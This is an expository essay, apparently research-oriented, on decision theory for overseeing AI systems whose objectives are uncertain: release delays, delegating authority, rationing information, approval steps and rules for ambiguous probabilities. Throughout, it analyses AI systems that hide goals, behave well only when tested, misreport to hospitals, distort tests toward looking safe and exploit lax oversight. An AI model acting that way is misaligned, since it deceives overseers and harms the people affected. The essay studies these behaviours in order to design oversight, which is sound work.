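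A longer wait alone would not expose a system that is hiding its goal and knows when the wait ends, because the system could behave well for 90 days as easily as for 14. The wait's only effect would be the slowdown, unless the laboratory used the time for tests that the system can't recognise.

A fixed wait is also a crude stopping rule, because it ends on the same day whatever people find. Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model is less crude, since the company says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. During the delay it moved staff to security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That is good evidence that the time was useful, although people learn little about what a company's models are trying to achieve by finding security flaws in its systems. Lifland estimates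 that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, so nearly all its value has to come from the work done during it.

In September, Amodei made the same point about slowing down in general. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment.

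### When AI advice replaces an overseer's own enquiry

Overseers increasingly use AI systems to help with the investigation, such as by summarizing transcripts or scoring a model's behaviour. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) apply the formula for an imperfect test to this kind of help. They prove that an explanation of a model's prediction has no value to an ideal reader who already has the prediction and the data behind it, because the explanation contains no new information. Explanations can help only people who, like real overseers, can't extract everything from the raw material, and even then the help may be small. Guo and colleagues cite an analysis of 370 studies, which found that adding an explanation to AI advice did not significantly improve people's decisions.

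Even advice that contains new information can make decisions worse, by persuading people to stop looking for more. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient. There is a 30% chance that the patient is a mild case, for whom treatment is worth 1, a 60% chance that treatment would do harm, worth −3, and a 10% chance that the patient is a severe case, for whom it is worth 3. Without advice, the doctor orders tests before deciding. The decisions are then worth 0.364 on average, and the tests cost 0.244.

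Now an AI system tells the doctor whether the patient's case is severe. If it is, the doctor treats. If it isn't, treatment looks bad on average and further tests no longer seem worth doing, so the doctor sends the patient home. Mild cases, which the tests would sometimes have identified, go untreated. The average value of the decisions falls by 17.6%, to 0.300, even though the advice is always right.

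The doctor benefits overall because the 0.244 saved on tests outweighs the loss from worse decisions, but the patients do not benefit. The same division exists in AI oversight, where the laboratory pays for the tests and other people bear much of the harm from a bad release. An overseer in that position will stop gathering information too soon, and perfect advice on one point can make them stop even sooner.

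Chen and colleagues prove that this can't happen when there are only two possibilities, whatever the payoffs, under a broad class of testing costs. It can happen with three or more, and the running case has three. An AI auditor that reliably detected whether the system hides a goal could reassure the overseer so much that nobody checks for corner-cutting. Chen and colleagues also show that making advice more informative can lower the quality of decisions before raising it, so a better AI auditor isn't always a safer one. These results are theoretical, and the size of the effect in real organisations is unknown.

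They recommend recording what people do after they receive AI advice, including the follow-up tests they order, the records they read and their final decisions. An overseer could go further and, before the AI auditor reports, set a minimum amount of independent checking, so that the auditor's answer can add to the enquiry but can't cut it short.

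## How much authority to give a system whose objectives are uncertain

Even good evidence usually leaves some doubt about a system's objective, and the overseer still has to decide how much to let the system do. The running case has three levels of authority, but a real overseer has many more, because they can change the system's tasks, information and tools, and which of its actions need approval. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) optimizes the amount of authority rather than the system's recommendation. It proposes that authority should change as the evidence does, and should depend mainly on outside checks rather than on the system's stated confidence.

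*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. An AI system that picks the options a manager sees and describes their trade-offs can hold real authority even though the manager signs every decision.

If releasing a model has negative expected value, limiting its authority can make the release worthwhile only if the limit reduces harm by a larger proportion than benefit. Suppose the overseer in the running case gives only a share s of users the broad release, and that benefit and harm shrink in proportion. The release is then worth s × (−14.5), so the best share is zero. Restricted release is worth +50.8 because supervision cuts the benefit of a good model by 40% but the harm from a hidden goal by 95%.

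### Handing over every decision

Herrmann and colleagues ask when an overseer, whom they call the principal, should let an agent choose for them. They start with an agent that shares the overseer's values and faces the same choices, so that only its beliefs are in doubt. The overseer should be willing to hand over any decision at all exactly when they totally trust the agent. Kevin Dorst and colleagues defined total trust in 2021. It means that for every quantity X and every level t,

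E[X | the agent expects X to be at least t] ≥ t.

If the overseer learns that the agent expects at least t, they come to expect at least t as well.

In Herrmann and colleagues' example, the world is in state a or state b, and the overseer thinks the two equally likely. The agent assigns 80% probability to a when a is the true state, and 90% to b when b is. One option is worth 1 in state a and −1 in state b, and the other is worth the reverse. Given the overseer's beliefs, each option has an expected value of 0. The agent always picks the option that suits the true state, so delegating is worth 1. Since the agent's beliefs are closer to the truth than the overseer's in both states, delegating any other choice that depends on the state would do no harm either.

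A well-informed agent can fail this condition by being overconfident. Suppose an AI system rates half of all software updates as 90% likely to be safe and the other half as 30% likely. The 30% rating is accurate, but only 70% of the updates rated 90% are safe. The overseer can't tell the updates apart and gives each a 50% chance of being safe.

| | Safe update gains 2, unsafe loses 3 | Safe update gains 1, unsafe loses 4 |
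|---|---|---|
| Worth installing if the chance of safety is above | 60% | 80% |
| Overseer decides alone (installs none) | 0 | 0 |
| System decides (installs those it rates at 90%) | +0.25 | −0.25 |

The system deserves authority over the first kind of update and not over the second.

*A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) states the same condition in terms of accuracy. The overseer totally trusts an agent about a quantity if they expect its estimate to be at least as accurate as their own under every strictly proper scoring rule (one that gives people no reason to misstate their beliefs). Accuracy under a single rule isn't enough, because the overconfident system has a lower average squared error than the overseer, 0.23 against 0.25, but would still lose them money on the second kind of update.

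An overseer who knows that a rating of "90%" really means 70% can also make the decision themselves and use the system's rating as advice. They would then gain 0.25 on the first kind of update and lose nothing on the second. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends a general view of this type, that an AI's output is part of a person's total evidence.

The condition becomes much stricter when the agent's values may also differ from the overseer's. An agent's beliefs and values together make up its disposition. Herrmann and colleagues prove that the overseer should be willing to hand over every decision only if, for each disposition they think the agent might have, learning that it has that disposition would make the overseer's preferences agree with the agent's. Whenever the overseer would then prefer one act to another, the agent must prefer it too.

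The proof constructs a decision that exposes any disagreement between the overseer and the agent. Suppose they would rank two acts differently if the agent had disposition d. Consider a choice between two plans that each lead to a different one of these acts if the agent has disposition d, and that have the same result otherwise. If the overseer lets the agent choose, the result is worse by the overseer's ranking if the agent has disposition d, and no better otherwise. The proof assumes that the overseer might face any such choice and that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values.

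The theorem implies that an overseer who gives a hidden goal any probability above zero can't justify handing over every possible decision. This holds whether the probability is 1% or one in a billion, because the theorem doesn't account for how much the overseer would lose. It can rule out unlimited authority, but it doesn't help choose between limited amounts.

### Handing over some decisions

Delegation is much easier to justify for one kind of choice. In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, a bet costs x and pays 1 if it rains, and the overseer thinks rain is 50% likely. The agent will estimate the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%. The overseer considers the agent far too cautious, and thinks rain is certain if the agent's estimate is 60% and impossible if it is 40%.

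At a price of 0.50, the overseer would gain nothing on average by betting alone. The agent would buy only when rain was coming, for an average gain of 0.25. Below 0.40 the agent always buys and above 0.60 it never does, and the overseer would do the same alone. Delegating is therefore no worse than betting alone at any price. The two can still disagree. At a price of 0.90, an overseer who learned that the agent put the chance of rain at 60% would want to buy, but the agent would refuse.

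The agent's reach matters as well. To take account of it, Herrmann and colleagues treat each choice as a gamble that the decider can accept or refuse, where refusing pays 0. The loss L is the average size of the decider's mistakes, counting both losing gambles accepted and winning gambles refused. The gain G is the average winnings from gambles rightly accepted. The score is

S = L − G,

and lower is better. The overseer should delegate if the agent's score on the gambles it would face is no higher than the overseer's own score on theirs.

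In one example, the gambles are boxes. The overseer and the agent have the same values and beliefs, and both open a box if its average content is at least zero.

| Box | Equally likely contents | Average | Choice | Loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Open | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Open | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Leave shut | 1.67 | 0 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Open | 0 | 2.5 |
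| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Open | 0 | 5 |

The overseer can reach only boxes 1 to 3, and each is equally likely to come up. Its average loss is 2.56 and its average gain is 2.67, so its score (loss minus gain, where lower is better) is −0.11. The agent can reach all five boxes and scores 1.53 − 3.10 = −1.57, so the overseer should delegate.

Expected payoffs give the same answer as the score here, 0.67 for the overseer and 1.9 for the agent, but they don't always. Suppose the overseer could reach one box that always holds 2 and another that holds either −100 or 60, while the agent could reach only a box that always holds 0.5. The overseer would rightly leave the risky box shut and earn 1 on average, twice as much as the agent. Yet the overseer's score would be worse, 14 compared with the agent's −0.5, because the score counts the missed 60 as a mistake. An overseer comparing two different sets of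 choices should use expected payoffs.

The overseer can also use expected payoffs to work out how much doubt about the agent's values is tolerable. In the five-box example, suppose there is a chance p that the agent wants to harm the overseer but knows no more than the overseer about what the boxes contain. A hostile agent would open box 3 and leave the good boxes shut. Delegating is still better if p is below 55%. If there is also a sixth box that always holds −50, a hostile agent would open it and a friendly one never would, so the limit on p falls to 9%. Overseers can often raise that limit by removing permissions that a good system would never use.

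### Rationing what the system knows

An overseer can also limit a system's authority by limiting its information. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study an overseer, such as a hospital, that doesn't know whether an AI is aligned with it or hostile.

In their example, a risky treatment would help 40% of patients and fail for the other 60%, and the hospital doesn't know which patients are which. Treating a patient who would benefit is worth 1, treating anyone else is −1, and not treating is 0. The hospital gives the AI an attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, without knowing how the attribute relates to who would benefit. The AI reports the share of each group that would benefit, and the hospital treats every group whose reported share is at least half.

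In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI reports this, so the payoff is 0.4. A hostile AI would report that treatment helps nobody in the smaller group and two-thirds of the larger one. That report fits what the hospital knows, because two-thirds of 60% is 40%. The hospital then treats the larger group, none of whom benefit, and the payoff is −0.6.

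Every choice of what to reveal therefore has a worst-case and a best-case payoff. Fudenberg and Liang study the efficient frontier, the set of payoff pairs for which no other choice can raise one payoff without lowering the other. The frontier runs from the distrust point (0, 0), where the hospital reveals nothing and treats nobody, to the trust point (−0.6, 0.4).

Between them the frontier bends at a hedge point, (−0.2, 0.2). The hospital reaches this point by revealing an attribute that singles out just under 20% of patients. A hostile AI can no longer get the remaining patients treated, because it would have to report that at least half of them need treatment, which is more than 40% of all patients. The worst it can do is get the small group treated when none of them need it.

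Only balanced groups, where between a third and two-thirds of patients need treatment, have a hedge point. For other groups, the frontier is a straight line, along which each additional patient the AI can influence adds as much to the best case as it takes from the worst. For example, if 25% of patients need treatment and the hospital reveals an attribute that identifies 1% of patients, the AI can cause at most 1% to get treatment they don't need. When few patients need treatment, the hospital should therefore reveal attributes that identify small groups where need may be high, and keep everyone else in one undivided group. Similarly, a bank could let an AI freeze accounts that match one rare fraud pattern and give it no way to single out any others.

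### Why the best policy jumps

To choose a point on the frontier, the hospital puts a weight α on the worst case and 1 − α on the best case. Fudenberg and Liang note that α can stand for the probability that the AI is hostile, although people also use such weighted sums to express caution when they can't defend a probability. The table gives each policy's value, with the best in bold.

| α | Trust | Hedge | Distrust |
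|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | **0.10** | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.36 | 0.04 | **0.056** | 0 |
| 0.48 | −0.08 | **0.008** | 0 |
| 0.52 | −0.12 | −0.008 | **0** |

Trust is best when α is below one-third, the hedge is best from there up to one-half, and distrust is best above that. The hospital never needs a policy between these three, because the frontier consists of straight segments and the weighted sum changes at a constant rate along each one, so its highest value is always at an end of a segment. The overseer who could release a model to any share of its users faced the same kind of choice, and the best share was zero.

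A small error in the estimate can therefore change the policy completely. If the hospital revises α from 32% to 35%, it should cut the share of patients a hostile AI could get wrongly treated from 60% to just under 20%. But as in the release decision, a small error near the tipping point does little harm. A hospital that chose trust would lose 0.016 if α was really 0.36. If α was really 0.6, it would lose 0.2, the most the hedge could ever gain.

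### Quotas and weaker information

Fudenberg and Liang (2026) have since revised *Friend or Foe* to let the hospital also fix the share of patients it treats and leave the AI to choose which ones. With a quota of 40%, a hostile AI can no longer get 60% of patients treated, so the worst case improves from −0.6 to −0.4. The value of trust is then 0.4 × (1 − 2α), twice the value of the hedge at any α below one-half, and the hedge point disappears from the frontier. The hospital trusts the AI fully if α is below one-half and not at all if it is above.

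Quotas limit how much harm a hostile AI can do, but each unit of possible gain still costs one unit of possible loss. The hospital can improve on this by choosing inputs that reveal less. In Fudenberg and Liang's example, treatment would help 4/9 of patients and α is 5/8, so the AI is more likely to be hostile than not. If the inputs could reveal anything, the hospital should shut the AI out. Suppose instead that the inputs can identify patients who will certainly benefit, but can't identify any whose chance of benefiting is below one-third. The hospital sets a quota of one-sixth of patients. In the best case they all benefit, for a payoff of 1/6. A hostile AI can do no worse than choose patients of whom a third benefit, for a payoff of −1/18. The weighted value is

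5/8 × (−1/18) + 3/8 × (1/6) = 1/36.

Giving the AI a little authority is therefore worthwhile here, even though the AI is probably hostile. The hospital also no longer has to switch abruptly between policies. As α rises, the hospital can use inputs that reveal less about who would be harmed, and lower the quota to match.

As α rises, the hospital should rely on the AI longest where the hospital itself is least sure what to do. Fudenberg and Liang give the example of a treatment that succeeds for 4/9 of patients under 40, 7/10 of those aged 40 to 75, and 1/10 of those over 75. By their formulas, the hospital should stop using the AI for the oldest group when α reaches 56%, for the middle group at 71%, and for the youngest at 90%. Weak inputs give a lot of protection when the base rate is near one-half but little when it is low, because almost any patient the AI picks at random would then be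 harmed.

This approach depends on the hospital knowing how much its inputs can reveal, and a capable AI may infer more from a scan or a set of notes than anyone expected. If the inputs in the example did identify patients who were sure to be harmed, a hostile AI would fill the quota with them, and the policy's value would be −1/24. The quota would still limit the harm to one-sixth of patients.

### What survives when the assumptions fail

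Fudenberg and Liang assume that a misaligned AI tries to do as much harm as possible, but most faults researchers have found in real systems are milder. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for training systems to prefer a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. If such a system turned out to be misaligned, it might accept a modest payment rather than gamble on a rebellion that would probably fail.

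Despite this objection, the worst-case payoff is still a lower bound, because no system with the same access could do more harm than a hostile one. But an overseer who treats every misaligned system as hostile will give too little authority. In the running example, treating systems that cut corners as if they had a hidden goal would lower the value of restricted release from 50.8 to 4, close to the point where withholding the model becomes better.

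The model also assumes that circumstances always favor the AI. In the best case, the AI is honest and the attribute happens to identify the patients who need treatment. An honest AI with a useless attribute would gain nothing. The weighted sum is therefore not an ordinary expected value, and the tipping points of one-third and one-half aren't suitable thresholds for real systems. The jump doesn't depend on this assumption, because it comes from the straight segments.

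The hedge can fail if the hospital doesn't know the base rate exactly. Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, but the hospital would believe a report of 45%. A hostile AI could report that 56% of the large group need treatment, and the hospital would treat that whole group, 80% of all patients. The payoff could then be as low as −0.4, twice the maximum loss the hedge was supposed to allow. A quota prevents this because the hospital treats 20% of patients whatever the AI reports.

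Herrmann and colleagues assume that the agent maximizes expected value, but a language model may choose differently each time. Their case against unlimited authority still holds, because an agent that sometimes picks the worse of two acts at random also fails their condition. Their case for narrow authority holds if the overseer can estimate how often the agent goes wrong on the task. For low-stakes, repeated tasks, they suggest learning this by trial and error, treating each decision to delegate as a pull on a slot machine with unknown odds. In their simulations, a standard learning rule settled on the better choice. They add that this becomes less useful as the stakes rise, and a system that hides its goal could build a good record on low-stakes tasks.

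Neither model includes tests to find out what kind of system the overseer is dealing with. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen use such tests on systems that can't tell a test from a real task. The limits on information and treatment rates would work even if every such test failed.

### When a system should ask and a person should check

Overseers can also vary a system's authority with the situation. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) describes a game in which an AI with a fixed way of behaving proposes an action at every step. The AI then chooses whether to act on its own ("play") or to "ask". At the same time, a person chooses whether to trust it or oversee it.

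| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | Proposed action goes ahead | Proposed action goes ahead |
| AI asks | Proposed action goes ahead | Person can approve it, replace it or shut the system down |

In Overman and Bayati's model, the person can intervene only if the AI asks and the person is overseeing. They leave out forced overrides because they want to know when a system would defer by choice.

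One paper shows that the AI and the person can share one reward, made up of a penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. In its first experiment, the penalty was 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. A check involves both asking and overseeing, so for a single step considered alone, it is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.2 ÷ 50 = 0.4% chance of preventing an unsafe action.

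Their main theorem covers games in which the players' incentives follow one common quantity, called a potential, so that a player who gains by changing their own behaviour raises the potential by the same amount. It also assumes that the person never benefits merely from being asked. Under these conditions, if the AI gains by switching from asking to acting on its own in some situation, the person can't lose. This is true by definition when the AI and the person share a reward, so the guarantee depends almost entirely on getting their rewards to match.

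Small mismatches can add up over a long task. If each side also has private rewards of up to κ per step, the person's loss from such a switch can be as large as 4κ ÷ (1 − γ), where the discount factor γ is the share of its value a reward keeps for each step it is delayed. With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss can reach 4 units, or 400 times the maximum private reward per step.

Overman and Bayati also prove that if any way of playing is completely safe, there is a safe one that uses the least oversight, and neither side can improve on it without making it unsafe. But learning can lead to a different outcome. If the person never oversees, asking lowers the AI's payoff by 0.1 and changes nothing, and if the AI never asks, overseeing is equally pointless. Neither side can do better by changing alone, even when the AI's next action would be a disaster. An overseer who gets used to approving everything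 could teach a system to stop asking.

In the experiments, the AI began by asking about half the time and the simulated human began by overseeing about half the time, and together they learned to behave safely. The first experiment used a program trained to cross a grid, to which the researchers then added lava. Violations fell to zero, with a check on 28% of steps, even though the simulated human only replaced dangerous moves with random safe ones. In the second, two language models with about 30 billion parameters learned to handle 144 office and household tasks with missing details, such as a request to place a first trade that doesn't give an amount. The model playing the AI asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. The other model played the human, and the researchers had marked in advance which steps were risky, so the results are weak evidence about how busy people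 would behave.

Overman and Bayati designed the game for systems that drift out of control unintentionally. A system with a hidden goal would play exactly when a check would stop it. An overseer concerned about hidden goals should therefore decide which actions need a person's approval, such as payments above a limit or changes to the system's own permissions, and block them until that approval is given. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a hidden goal and would use one such action to cause the full 10,000 units of harm in the running case. The expected loss is 100 units, so an approval step that would stop the action is worth up to 100 units of staff time and delay.

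## Choosing when no single set of probabilities can be defended

The approval step worth up to 100 units at a 1% chance of a hidden goal would be worth only 10 at 0.1%, and 2,000 at 20%. An overseer may be unable to say which probability is right. It can't be estimated from past frequencies, because nobody has a large collection of models that investigators have checked and found to hide goals. Experts looking at the same record can differ by a factor of a hundred. Because of non-identifiability, further tests may also leave the odds between a hidden goal and the intended objective unchanged.

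Economists call a situation where no single set of probabilities can be defended "ambiguity". Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, takes the term from Daniel Ellsberg, who used it in 1961 for cases where a person can list the possible states of the world but doesn't put probabilities on them. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, object to using a convenient prior in such cases, because there is often little credible basis for choosing one. An overseer who enters a 1% probability only because the formula requires one gets a precise answer that others have little reason to believe.

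### Keeping a range of probabilities

The overseer can keep every probability that the evidence doesn't rule out, instead of choosing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee. Each member has exact probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule, but the members may disagree. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) uses the same kind of set for regulation, where a regulator can ask whether a risk is acceptable under every plausible scenario.

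Ellsberg's best-known example is an urn of 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the opposite. A committee can represent these people's beliefs if its members all put the chance of red at one-third but put the chance of blue anywhere from zero to two-thirds. People with these preferences may prefer known odds. They may also suspect that whoever offers the bet has fixed the urn. An overseer has similar grounds for suspicion if the evidence comes from a developer who wants to release the model.

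Evidence can narrow the range. Suppose the probability of a hidden goal in the running case is between 0.1% and 20%, with corner-cutting fixed at 9%. After a clean result from the audit that catches 80% of hidden goals, the range is 0.02% to 5.1%. But an overseer who starts with a range of 0 to 100% can't narrow it with any imperfect test, because it includes probabilities so close to 0 or 100% that the result hardly changes them.

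Evidence can also widen the range. Suppose an overseer has no idea how likely a model is to be honest. The overseer tosses a fair coin without seeing how it lands, then asks the model. Before the model answers, the chance of heads is 50%. If it answers "heads", a committee member who is sure the model is honest raises the chance to 100%, and one who is sure it lies lowers it to 0%. The answer "tails" would split them just as widely. This effect, called dilation, is one reason Good's theorem about free evidence can fail for an overseer with a range.

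### Whether every choice implies a best guess

A single choice doesn't commit the overseer to one probability, although a common reply is that the overseer must act and that any action implies one. In the running case, an overseer who chooses restricted release acts as if the probability of a hidden goal were anywhere from 0.32% to about 10%.

Judging each option by its worst expected value can cause trouble, however, when a person faces two choices in a row. *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) describes a person who is offered two bets, one straight after the other. Bet A loses 10 if some claim is true and wins 15 if it is false. Bet B wins 15 if the claim is true and loses 10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5, so nobody should refuse both. But suppose the person puts the probability of the claim between 10% and 80% and judges each bet by its worst expected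 value. Bet A is worth −5 at 80%, and Bet B is worth −7.5 at 10%, so the person refuses both and gives up a certain 5.

Elga considers several repairs. The person could use the midpoint of the range, 45%, and would then take both bets. But if the evidence is too thin to support a probability of exactly 45%, it is also too thin to support betting as if 45% were right. The person could instead plan to take Bet B after refusing Bet A. Elga objects that refusing Bet A doesn't change the possible gains and losses from Bet B, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat Bet B differently afterward. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person always has exact probabilities.

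According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other philosophers found a decision rule for ranges of probabilities that forbids refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. The rule has odd consequences in other problems, and some philosophers think that refusing both bets is sometimes permissible. For an overseer, the example is a better argument for judging measures together than for inventing a single probability. If one committee decides on release and another on monitoring, each could reject its measure because of that measure's worst case, even though adopting both would be a certain gain.

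### Four rules

Four rules are in common use for choosing with a range.

Maximin picks the action with the best worst case. The statistician Abraham Wald developed it for choices with no probabilities at all. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, extended it to sets of probabilities. For a set P, the rule is

maxₐ min over p in P of Eₚ[u(a, x)],

where Eₚ is the expected value under the probabilities p. They derived it from conditions on a person's preferences. One is an aversion to uncertainty, which makes hedging attractive. Another is that mixing two options with the same sure thing never reverses a preference between them.

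Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, picks the action whose largest regret across the sets of probabilities being considered is smallest. An action's regret under a given set of probabilities is the expected payoff of the best action under those probabilities minus the action's own expected payoff.

Leonid Hurwicz's rule, also from 1951, picks the action with the highest weighted sum of its worst and best cases. The hospital used this rule to decide how far to trust its AI. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) points out that the weights could vary with how far apart the two cases are.

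The overseer can also average over the range, which means giving each probability in it a weight.

The table gives the expected payoffs in the running case for three probabilities of a hidden goal, with corner-cutting at 9%.

| | 0.1% | 2% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad release | 76.4 | −115.5 | −1,933.5 |
| Restricted release | 55.8 | 45.2 | −55.6 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The worst case and the largest regret always occur at one end of the range, because each payoff changes linearly with the probability. The best entry in each column is in bold.

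| | Worst case, 0.1–2% | Largest regret, 0.1–2% | Worst case, 0.1–20% | Largest regret, 0.1–20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad release | −115.5 | 160.7 | −1,933.5 | 1,933.5 |
| Restricted release | **45.2** | **20.6** | −55.6 | **55.6** |
| Withhold | 0 | 76.4 | **0** | 76.4 |

With the narrow range, both rules lead to restricted release. With the wide range, maximin leads to withholding the model, but minimax regret still leads to restricted release, because withholding would do 76.4 worse than the best option if the probability is really 0.1%, while restricting would do 55.6 worse if it is really 20%.

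An overseer who used no probabilities would withhold the model under either rule. The worst payoff is −500 under restricted release and 0 if the model is withheld, and the largest regrets are 500 and 100 respectively. The same reasoning would apply to any useful model that might conceivably hide a goal, so an overseer who wants to release anything has to rule out some probabilities.

### What each rule is sensitive to

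In the running case, maximin depends only on the top of the range, so an overseer who uses it makes the same choices as one who is certain that the top figure is right. The overseer switches from restricting to withholding when the top passes about 10.1%. At 10.2%, restricted release has a worst case of −0.7 and a best case of 55.8, so the overseer gives up the chance of 55.8 to avoid the chance of −0.7.

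Minimax regret depends on both ends of the probability range. With the top at 20%, raising the bottom from 0.1% to 0.4% is enough to make withholding the model the choice under this rule, because the maximum regret from withholding falls to 54.2. Minimax regret can also be less cautious than maximin when risks are low. If the range is 0 to 0.5%, minimax regret leads to a broad release, while maximin leads to a restricted one.

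Minimax regret also depends on which actions are available, including ones it would never choose. Suppose the range is 0.1% to 21%. Restricting the model has a maximum regret of 61.2 and withholding it has 76.4, so the rule restricts it. If broad release is not an option, the maximum regret of withholding falls to 55.8, because the best alternative is now restricted release, and the rule withholds the model. A developer who wants a restricted release could therefore help its case by also proposing a broad one.

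Under Hurwicz's rule, the choice depends on the weight given to the worst case. For probabilities from 0.1% to 20%, the overseer should restrict the model if that weight is between 1.1% and 50.1%. In this example, setting the weight amounts to picking a single probability, because every action does best at 0.1% and worst at 20%, except withholding, which is always worth 0. A weight of 50%, for instance, is equivalent to using the midpoint of the range.

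Averaging has a similar problem, because the result depends on how the probabilities are weighted. If every probability from 0.1% to 20% is equally likely, the mean is about 10%, and restricted release is worth only 0.1. If the probability is as likely to be between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%, the mean is 3.8%, and restricted release is worth about 35. An overseer who couldn't defend one probability will have trouble defending either set of weights.

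Manski points out that minimax regret, unlike maximin, can favour dividing a population between two options. If benefit and harm are proportional to the number of users, the overseer could offer restricted release to 69% of the planned users. The largest regret would fall from 55.6 to 38.1, because either mistake would affect only part of the population. With a single probability, as before, it would be best to include everyone or no one. But the harm from a hidden goal may not shrink with the number of users, since one system pursuing that goal with the right access could be enough to cause it.

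### Who draws the range

One objection is that the decision now depends on the width of the range, as it used to depend on the single probability. Under maximin, anyone who wants to stop a release only has to insist that 11% is possible. The objection is fair, but the dispute is now narrower, because two people who would never agree on a single probability might still agree on whether 11% is credible.

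The range of probabilities also depends on how the overseer combines sources. In an example from Manski, three clinicians' records put a survival rate at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the rate is the same for all their patients and each range is right, it must lie in the overlap, between 50% and 60%. Suppose three lines of evidence put the probability of a hidden goal at 0.5–20%, 0.1–2% and 0.05–5%. If all three are right, the probability is between 0.5% and 2%, and restricted release is the best action throughout that range. If the overseer knows only that at least one is right, the range is 0.05% to 20%, and the rules lead to different actions. The overseer should therefore consider how far to trust each source before debating which rule to use.

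Some ranges come from gaps in the data. Suppose tests can reproduce 80% of the situations that an agent will meet in a hospital, and the agent misbehaves in 1% of the situations tested. Nobody has seen how it behaves in the other 20%. Its overall rate of misbehaviour could be anything from 0.8%, if it never misbehaves there, to 20.8%, if it always does. More tests of the same kind will make the 1% estimate more precise but won't narrow the range. The overseer can narrow it by assuming, for example, that the agent misbehaves at most five times as often in the unseen situations. The overall rate is then at most 1.8%, and other people can judge whether five is a credible limit.

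### Rules for problems that data can't settle

Economists call a quantity partially identified if unlimited data of the available kind would still leave a range of possible values. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes how a decision-maker using minimax regret should act in this situation, when a test's result may differ systematically from the truth. If the possible gap is small compared with the test's random error, they should follow the result as if there were no gap. If it is larger, they should follow the result only some of the time, by choosing partly at random. If it is large enough, they should ignore the test. An overseer who thinks a system might behave very differently in use than in testing may therefore be right to give a good test score no weight.

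Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, average over the uncertainty that data can settle and use the largest loss or regret for the rest. Data never update a prior on something they can't identify, so a Bayesian's decision would depend on that prior however much evidence came in.

Suppose a laboratory is considering a safety filter whose net benefit in use could be up to 10 units above or below its net benefit in tests. The tests aren't finished, but the laboratory thinks the test figure has a 20% chance of being 30 and an 80% chance of being −6. If it treats the mean, 1.2, as the true test figure, the benefit in use is between −8.8 and 11.2. The largest regret is then a loss of 8.8 from adopting the filter or a missed benefit of 11.2 from rejecting it, so the laboratory adopts it. If it instead calculates the largest regret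 for each possible test figure and then averages, it gets 12.8 for adopting and 11.2 for rejecting, so it rejects the filter. Using the mean fails here because the largest regret isn't a linear function of the test figure.

Christensen and colleagues prove that acting on the estimate in this way can be worse than averaging, even with large samples. They applied both methods to job training for young people in Germany, using 14 trials from various countries, and the recommendations differed for some groups.

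Adusumilli (2026), in *You've Got to Be Efficient*, criticises simple limits like the 10 units in this example because they are hard to choose and the same limit may mean very different things for a quantity near 50% and one near 90%. Adusumilli allows for every possible prior and for a wrong link between the data and the quantity of interest, such as a drug trial in one state that may not represent the whole country. For estimation and for choosing a treatment, the best decision with large samples is the same as if the link were right. The proof relies on symmetry, since the error could push the result either way. This gives an overseer little reassurance, because a system that hides a goal would distort its tests in one direction, towards looking safe.

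### Acting on the most worrying plausible hypothesis

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rule for deciding which hypotheses to worry about. Imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data, and suppose one of the theories is correct. If the committee goes by the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, it can't underestimate the danger. Real theories aren't equally plausible, so the rule drops the implausible ones.

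One method ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory in the set if that theory's probability is at least a fraction α of the total probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. A guardrail, which checks each action before the system takes it, then blocks the action if its probability of harm is too high under any theory in the set.

In the running case, the intended objective always stays in the set. Corner-cutting stays if α is at most 9 ÷ 99, or about 9.1%, and the hidden goal stays if α is at most 1%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an action has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm if the model does what is intended, 2% if it cuts corners and 60% if it hides a goal. The probability-weighted average is 0.87%, so a guardrail that uses the average and blocks any action above 3% would allow this one. A guardrail that uses the highest chance of harm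 among the objectives in the set would also allow the action with α at 5%, because that chance is 2%. With α at 0.5%, it would block the action, because the hidden goal stays in the set and raises the highest chance to 60%.

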